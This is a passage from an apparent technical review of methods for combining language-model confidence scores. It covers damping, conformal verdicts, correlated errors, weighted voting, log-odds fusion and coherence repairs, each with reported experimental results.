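Saka instead weakened the evidence by raising each likelihood ratio to the power 1/√k, where k is the number of paragraphs. In the example, nine paragraphs then count as three, and the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.688. This is above 1/2, so the verdict is right, but only because the probability stays closer to the prior of 0.898. It is still below the prior, so the calculation still treats the paragraphs as evidence against a violation.

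Saka also recommends removing Dempster's rule, which had an AUROC of only 0.541 with the word-frequency scores on 1,000 cases. Saka did not report a separate result for the rule with either language model's scores, and the word-frequency result may not apply to them because the two kinds of score contain different priors. About 90% of the training cases had violations, so the logistic regression would tend to give an uninformative paragraph a score of about 0.9. A rule that assumes an even prior treats this score as strong evidence of a violation, and combining 25 such paragraphs would produce near certainty even though none of them was informative.

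Bayesian updating with a prior of 0.898 suits the word-frequency scores better, with an AUROC of 0.817. Its probabilities were still poor. Their Brier score was 0.222, worse than the 0.092 a program would have scored by giving every case a probability of 0.898. Dempster's rule could also fail on language models' scores, because multiplying many high scores quickly pushes the result toward certainty, but the result of 0.541 does not measure that.

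### What the conformal layer achieved

Saka's more positive findings concern a conformal layer, a step that uses cases with known outcomes to decide when the system should give a verdict. It sets a score threshold for each verdict so that the verdicts it keeps include the true one in at least, say, 90% of new cases. This guarantee holds if the new cases resemble the old ones, and it doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. The system issues a verdict if only one remains, and a lawyer reviews the case if both do.

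With a target of 90%, the verdicts the combined system kept included the true one in 91% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8 and 92% for GPT-5.5. Cases sent to a lawyer count as successes in these figures, so the automatic verdicts alone may have been right less than 90% of the time. The table shows what happened to the decisions after Saka removed Dempster's rule. The last row follows from the figures for automatic verdicts and for errors among all cases.

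| | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8, combined | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided automatically | 50.6% | 21.5% | 59.3% | 21.6% |
| Potential errors sent to a lawyer | 68.5% | 86.6% | 67.8% | 87.2% |
| All cases with a wrong automatic verdict | 7.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Automatic verdicts that were wrong | 14% | 22% | 12% | 20% |

Saka regards the combined system as safer because it sent more potential errors to a lawyer and let fewer through. But it also decided less than half as many cases, and a larger share of its verdicts were wrong.

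A tuned version did much better, deciding 14% of cases automatically with 96.8% accuracy. Only 0.5% of all cases received a wrong automatic verdict. That test used 1,000 cases, but each language model had scored only 200, so the result must come from the word-frequency scores. A program that always answered "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of these cases. The system exceeded its error limit for the rarer outcome, no violation, in 46% of the random splits of the data.

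### How much dependent evidence is worth

Even with correct likelihood ratios, multiplying them overstates the evidence if the sources share errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a 1985 result by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler for sources whose errors follow a normal curve. If the errors have the same spread and a correlation of r between each pair, k sources are worth

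k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The table applies this to five scores of 0.8 with an even prior, so that each has odds of 4.

| Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent sources | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 0.959 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.885 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 |

These probabilities are only illustrations, because the errors in confidence scores may not be normally distributed, but they show how quickly extra sources lose their value. At a correlation of 0.6, no number of further scores of 0.8 could raise the combined probability above 0.91. Under the same formula, Saka's damping assumes that the correlation falls as paragraphs are added, from 0.25 when nine paragraphs count as three to 0.17 when 25 count as five.

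The relevant correlation, r, is between the sources' errors. Two accurate sources will give similar scores because both usually get the answer right, and this similarity is no reason to discount them. Measuring r therefore requires cases with known answers.

Systems can also create dependence. Wu notes that if a model sees a summary of earlier sources before it reads the next one, its readings are no longer independent, even if the sources are. A misunderstanding of one document can then affect how the model reads later ones. Wu proposes grouping sources that have a common origin and discounting them as a group.

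### When a language model does the combining

In many systems a language model reads all the reports and combines them. Developers sometimes tell it to count each source only once, to prevent double counting. In October 2026, Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on problems with exact answers. Each prompt described a hidden value of 0 or 1 and gave six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source and stated all the relevant probabilities in the prompt.

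The instruction told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. The next table shows how much information following it can discard. It gives the probability that the hidden value is 1 when all six reports give it as 1 and the prior is even, calculated from the weights that Shao and colleagues derive.

| Correlation within a source | Exact probability | Counting each source once |
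|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Counting each source once is correct only when its later reports add no new evidence. If the reports' errors are independent, having the same source is not a reason to ignore any of them.

The experimenters measured the average squared distance between each model's answer and the exact probability. In the table below, a positive change means the instruction brought the answers closer to the exact probability. The second column shows how many of 744 answers matched the result of counting once when the errors were independent.

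| Model | Answers that matched | Change, correlation 0 | Change, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, which made their answers less accurate when the reports' errors were independent, because it replaced a correct calculation with a cruder one. Without the instruction, all but three of their 5,952 answers across the four levels of correlation were within 0.001 of the exact probability.

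Claude Haiku 5.5 gained from the instruction only when the correlation was high. Without the instruction, the model itself double-counted agreeing reports from the same source, even though the prompt described their dependence. At a correlation of 1, three matching reports from one source are worth one report, but Haiku counted them as about 2.9. The older open-weight models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. Giving each of two agreeing sources a weight of 2.9 instead of 1 would turn a correct probability of 0.78 into 0.97.

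GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem of staying too close to the prior. It improved when the errors were independent, but not by following the instruction. In 164 of its 165 matching answers, counting once gave the same probability as the prior. At a correlation of 1, its small improvement could be due to chance.

Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining that copies add no information but that different reports from one source may add some. The note hardly worsened the results of any of the four models, but it helped much less than the counting instruction where that instruction worked, such as with Haiku at a correlation of 1.

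Real systems rarely have the probabilities that these prompts supplied. In a further test, the experimenters replaced some of the numbers with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 when given all the numbers. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the exact answer depended on the missing numbers. The models' success in the main test therefore shows that they can do the calculation, but not that they can judge how dependent two news reports are.

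### Models that make the same mistakes

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent evidence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. It counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

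| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for those factors. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore does not ensure independent errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

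Besides shared training, the agreement could also come from some wrong options being more tempting than others, or from a mistake in the answer key, which would make accurate models appear to err together. A tempting option is still a problem for a system that treats agreement as independent confirmation.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would be right on 98% of the questions where they agreed. If they chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both erred, this would fall to 96%. Both figures assume that one model's failure on a question does not make the other's more likely. If both models also failed on 10% of the questions, instead of the 4% expected by chance, about 8% of their shared answers would be wrong, four times the rate for independent models.

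Shared errors also affect systems in which one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and compared their verdicts with the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The overestimates were especially large for models from the judge's own company. A high score from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than that model's accuracy suggests, by an amount that depends on the pair of models.

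## What averaging, weighted voting and repairs can achieve

A rule can improve decisions even if its result can't be read as a probability. Right answers only need to have somewhat higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question 16 times and 9 of the answers are wrong, so a plain majority vote picks the wrong answer. If the wrong answers have an average score of 6.5 out of 10 and the right ones 9, a vote weighted by score gives 58.5 to the wrong answer and 63 to the right one.

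### How much a weighted vote gains

Zhang and colleagues tested weighted voting with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on eight classification tasks such as judging grammar and spotting paraphrases. They drew 16 outputs for each question and compared three kinds of vote. In the first, the model gave only an answer. In the second, it also rated itself very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and its answer counted three times, twice or once. In the third, it rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the answer was weighted by that score.

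| Vote | Accuracy | Spread of the weights (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 73.1% | (all equal) |
| Three levels of confidence | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 78.3% | 1.69 |

Weighting votes by the scores gained 5.2 percentage points over the plain majority. The scores also varied much more than the three levels, which matters because weights that hardly differ rarely change a result. With sixteen votes, two possible answers and scores between 8 and 10, seven votes total at most 70 and nine total at least 72, so the weights could only break ties.

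Some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the weights. The plain majority vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the three votes counted different sets of answers. Counting the third set without weights would have isolated the effect of the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the confidence request did not change accuracy in open models, which makes this explanation less likely, but GPT-4.1 nano was not one of those models.

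Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a small illustration that scores can carry information about rank order, not as evidence that the scores are calibrated. They advise developers to check the scores on their own task first. A weighted vote also depends on the size of the weights, not just their order, and the only justification for treating one "very confident" answer as equal to three "uncertain" ones is that it worked on these tasks.

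### Adding log-odds after a debate

Elahi and colleagues compared more elaborate rules on 30 pairs of open models. The tasks were yes/no questions about a passage, college-level MMLU questions, hate speech detection and two tests of recognizing an author's stance on a topic. Each model answered, read the other's reasoning and answered again, which gave four answers and four scores per question. The researchers recalibrated the scores on labelled cases before combining them.

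The weighted vote multiplies the log-odds of each score by a weight fitted to labelled cases, then adds up the results for each answer. The fusion rule first chooses one answer per model, taking the answer from after the debate if the debate raised that model's log-odds by more than a fitted threshold, and the earlier answer otherwise. If the two models' answers agree, the rule adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the answer with the higher score and subtracts the other's log-odds from its own.

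The table shows results for verbalized scores, averaged over the five tasks. The second column compares the system with the better single model on discrimination, measured by accuracy as the system rejects more and more of its least confident answers. F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Method | Accuracy under rejection (points) | F1 (points) | Calibration error | Brier score |
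|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's answer after debate | −1.8 | −3.6 | 0.034 | 0.214 |
| Same, with debate only after disagreement | +1.7 | +1.0 | 0.069 | 0.208 |
| Weighted vote | +3.0 | +1.3 | 0.202 | 0.250 |
| Fusion | +4.7 | +1.2 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| Fusion with a discount | +4.7 | +1.2 | 0.063 | 0.202 |

Fusion discriminated best on average and improved on the single model in all five tasks. The weighted vote gained 12.5 points on MMLU but lost about 2.5 on each of the stance tests, where the right label depends more on interpretation.

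Neither rule preserved the calibration of its inputs. The method with the lowest calibration error uses a single recalibrated score, and it had the worst discrimination. Combining scores therefore improved the ranking but worsened calibration. The discount, which multiplies the combined log-odds by a fitted constant, corrected much of the calibration error without changing any decisions.

The debate contributed little to the ranking. In the comparison by Elahi and colleagues, fusing the models' first answers without debate came within 0.45 points of the full method for the median pair, and within 0.08 points when the inputs were token-probability scores. Most of the benefit evidently came from asking two models and adding their log-odds, although Elahi and colleagues conclude that both of their steps matter. The comparison does not include a plain mean of the two scores.

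### Giving uncertain sentences less weight

Long texts often contain a few decisive sentences among many irrelevant ones. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, propose a rule for this case, which they call tempered evidence fusion. A model reads each sentence of a social media post separately and gives token probabilities for the positions the author might hold. The rule then calculates

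score(c) = sum of wᵢ × log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) over all sentences i,

where pᵢ is the probability of position c given sentence i. The weight wᵢ is 1 minus the entropy of the sentence's probabilities, divided by the highest entropy possible. It is 0 when all positions are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain.

Suppose one sentence gives a position 0.95 and eight others give it 0.40.

| Rule | Result for the position | Decision |
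|---|---|---|
| Majority of sentences | 1 vote to 8 | Against |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.46 | Against |
| Sum of log-odds | −0.30 | Against |
| Tempered sum of log-odds | +2.01 | For |

The first sentence has a weight of 0.71 and the others have 0.03 each, so the eight weak sentences have little effect on the result. This is right if a score of 0.40 usually means that a sentence is irrelevant to the question, but not if the eight sentences are independent pieces of weak evidence, which together would outweigh the strong one. The rule also doesn't prevent double counting, so an emphatic point that an author repeats in three sentences gets three times the weight.

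Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 8,358 Chinese and English posts about subjects such as the economy and the environment. The prompt offered two opposing positions. On average across five models and both languages, the rule was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the best of three simpler methods: a single judgment of the whole post, a majority vote of the sentences and the mean of the sentence probabilities.

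The gain depended heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the tempered sum of log-odds reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a single judgment of the whole post. The majority (55.8%) and the mean (56.6%) did worse than the single judgment. The untempered sum reached 68.2%, so the weights added only 2 points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the untempered sum did worse than the mean, but the tempered sum beat the best simple method by 4.1 points. With Qwen3-14B, the gain was only 1.2 points.

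Two features of the data make these gains hard to generalize. Software agents rewrote ambiguous posts to make the labelled position explicit, which favours a rule that relies on a few explicit sentences. On Chinese posts about the economy, every method with every model was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two positions. The labels, the prompt or the models' understanding of the positions must have been wrong, and weighting the sentences differently could not fix that.

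### Letting a model combine the judgments

A language model can also replace the formula. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) call this "LLM-as-a-Fuser" in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 350 pairs of answers from the JudgeBench test, each with one correct answer and one containing a subtle error. Several models chose the better answer and gave a score and an explanation. Another model, the fuser, then read the question, both answers and all the judgments, and made the final choice.

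| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge (Qwen3-235B) | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| Plain majority | 80.0% | 0.108 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 80.0% | 0.104 |
| Vote that also uses entropy | 81.7% | 0.085 |
| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 0.064 |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 0.214 |
| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.441 |

Weighting the votes by confidence did not improve on the plain majority here, unlike in the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano. The votes came from different models this time, and a score of 90 can mean different things depending on the model.

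Qwen3-235B overruled the majority in 46 cases and was right in 34 of them, while GPT-4o overruled it in 118 cases and was right in 6. Only four of the twelve fusers tested beat the plain majority, and Tian and colleagues picked the best one using the same 350 pairs on which they measured its success. A developer has to choose the fuser before seeing the results, so the 86.3% is probably a somewhat optimistic estimate of how well the method would do on new cases.

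The best fuser's success is also weak evidence that the scores are useful. Its instructions were to note the scores but concentrate on the quality of the explanations, and it could also work out the answer again, whereas a formula that receives only numbers can't assess explanations or rework the answer.

### Recalibration, joint questions and averaging

Developers can try to repair the scores before or after combining them. Each repair addresses one or two of the five conditions: the right scale, independence from wording, coherence, the right kind of quantity and known dependence.

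Recalibrating on labelled cases fixes the scale of the scores. The developer can also use the labels to estimate the probability or likelihood ratio that the rule needs. Recalibration does not remove the effects of wording or dependence, and it can make coherence worse, as Platt scaling did for GPT-5.1's forecasts. Even a plain average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated when the forecasts differ. Elahi and colleagues found that one further adjustment, multiplying the log-odds of the final score by a constant, reduced the error of most combined scores to that of simpler methods or lower. If labelled cases are scarce, it makes sense to use them to recalibrate the output that the system will act on.

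Asking a model linked questions together restores coherence with almost no extra effort, as Andrews and Sarkar found with gpt-oss-120b. It does not make the answers accurate or put them on the right scale. The developer also has to know all the questions in advance, and the answers are no longer separate judgments.

Averaging over wordings does not remove any bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for writing 95. It also does not prevent double counting if the system then treats the averages as independent evidence. Averaging removes only part of the incoherence. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of the same forecasts, violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to 1 fell by 42%. If the runs varied independently, random variation caused a little under half of the squared violations, and averaging more runs would not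 remove the rest.

### A discount for dependence

Elahi and colleagues used a discount that directly corrects for double counting. If two models agree and each has a score of 0.8, adding their log-odds gives a combined score of 0.94. The median fitted discount of 0.65 lowers this to 0.86. By the formula for correlated sources in the previous section, the two models then count as 1.3 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54 between their errors. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings.

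A single constant corrects for the average amount of dependence. The right combined score might be 0.80 for two models that made the same mistake and 0.94 for two that noticed different evidence, but both pairs get 0.86. The constant also corrects any overconfidence left in the inputs, so a value of 0.65 does not prove that dependence was the only problem. Fitting it requires labelled cases, unlike the fixed damping in the court experiment. The discount has no effect on wording or coherence.

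### Moving scores to the nearest coherent set

If the scores for a set of claims are incoherent, a program can replace them with the closest scores that fit a probability distribution. Take a score of 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. The new scores must be p and 1 − p, and the usual choice is the p that minimizes the sum of squared changes,

(p − 0.7)² + (1 − p − 0.6)².

The minimum is at p = (0.7 + 1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.55, so the repaired scores are 0.55 and 0.45. Each score moves by 0.15.

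Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, study this method for any finite set of events. They prove that for a broad class of distance measures there is exactly one nearest coherent set, and that the confidence scores stay unchanged only if they were already coherent. They also explain a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that every proper scoring rule (one that rewards forecasters for stating what they think) has a matching distance. Replacing incoherent confidence scores with the nearest coherent set by that distance improves the total score under the rule, whatever happens.

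The example shows how this works for the sum of squared errors.

| | Original scores (0.7 and 0.6) | Repaired scores (0.55 and 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| If the claim is true | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| If the claim is false | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The total error falls by 0.045 in both cases, which is the squared distance the scores moved (0.15² + 0.15²). No labelled examples are needed.

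Which scores are nearest depends on how distance is measured, however. Hess and Levine give an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen, and scores of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. They use the distance that matches the logarithmic scoring rule, and the same distance with the old and new scores swapped. The table adds least squares as a third.

| Distance | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
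|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Logarithmic, reversed | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

All three sets are coherent, but the second event's odds are about 0.12 in one and 0.43 in the others. A system that multiplies odds would be sensitive to which set it used, and coherence does not determine which one to use. Hess and Levine recommend the logarithmic distance to a forecaster who expects a logarithmic score. They recommend the reversed distance for combining observers who have each counted how often an event happened in separate trials, but a language model's confidence scores are not counts of this kind.

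### Why a coherent set need not be accurate

The theorem guarantees that the repair lowers the total error, but the remaining error can still be large. In the example, the repair removes between 7% and 10% of the error. If the claim is almost certainly true, 0.55 is still a poor estimate. Scores of 0.05 for the claim and 0.95 for its negation would have been coherent but far worse.

The guarantee also does not cover individual scores. When the claim is true, the repair raises the squared error of its score from 0.09 to 0.2025, which is offset by a larger improvement in the other score. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a model that scores a claim at 1 whenever it is true and at 0 whenever it is false, but always scores its negation at 0.5. Least squares turns the perfect scores into 0.75 and 0.25. A system that uses only the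 claim's score would do better without the repair, but the scores alone do not show which of them is wrong.

Repairs can also make accurate scores worse if they impose the wrong logical relations. Suppose a football forecaster correctly gives the home team a 0.45 chance of winning and the visitors 0.25. A developer who forgets that matches can end in a draw might add 0.15 to each so that they sum to 1, giving 0.60 and 0.40. Theoretical guarantees for repairs don't cover this case. For example, the 2025 paper *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* assumes that the reference distribution obeys the imposed relations, at least approximately.

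In practice, the gains usually seem to be moderate. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), moving four models' scores to the nearest coherent set lowered the average Brier score from 0.220 to 0.208, or 5.5%. Yuan and colleagues compared this repair with several others on the same GPT-5.1 forecasts. For each question, they generated its negation, a set of alternative outcomes and a chain of broader and narrower events, such as winning an election by at least 1% or at least 5%.

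| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Joint revision by a model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Joint revision by a trained model | −9.3% | −86% |

Negative figures are improvements. Of the two repairs that made the forecasts fully coherent without special training, one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than either repair but left over half of the incoherence. The Brier scores cover only the original questions, because the generated ones had no recorded outcomes. This helps explain why using the nearest coherent set improved accuracy only slightly, since the theorem applies to the total score over all the linked questions.

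The best method used a version of Qwen3.6-35B that Yuan and colleagues had trained on questions with known outcomes. The model was given the forecasts for all the linked questions and the reasoning behind them. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for the nearest coherent set. Using the logical relations between the numbers evidently improved the forecasts by a few percent, and most of the remaining improvement came from the reasoning, which an aggregation rule that receives only scores cannot use.

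### A test against simpler methods

Developers can find out whether a formal rule is worth using by comparing it, on labelled cases, with a plain mean of the same scores and with the model's single judgment after reading everything at once. Both comparisons are necessary because if a rule beats the mean but not the single judgment, splitting the problem into parts has gained nothing. In the court experiment, for example, a model's overall probability was better calibrated than the result of combining its paragraph scores.

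The developer must not have used the cases to fit weights, thresholds or discounts. The measure should match the use: accuracy if the system only picks an answer, AUROC if it ranks cases for review, and the Brier score if someone will act on the number as a probability. As the debate experiment showed, a rule can win on one of these measures and lose on another.

When the measure is accuracy, only the cases where two methods disagree help to decide between them. If they disagree on 20 cases and the formal rule is right in 12, that is weak evidence, because a fair coin would do at least as well 25% of the time. If the rule is right in 15, a coin would do at least as well only 2% of the time. Two methods that agree on 95% of cases would need about 400 labelled cases to produce 20 disagreements.

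Simpler methods should be given the same resources as the elaborate ones they are compared with. Wu and colleagues found that reading posts sentence by sentence used about three times the resources of a single judgment, so it would be fairer to compare it with the mean of three single judgments. For GPT-5.1's forecasts, averaging repeated runs beat most of the more elaborate repairs.

A rule may win only because it suits one wording of the prompt, so the comparison is also worth repeating with reworded prompts. When Wu and colleagues cut the prompt for Qwen2.5-7B down to the bare instruction, the accuracy of tempered evidence fusion fell from 70.2% to 68.6%, but its lead over the best simple method grew from 8.7 to 9.4 points.
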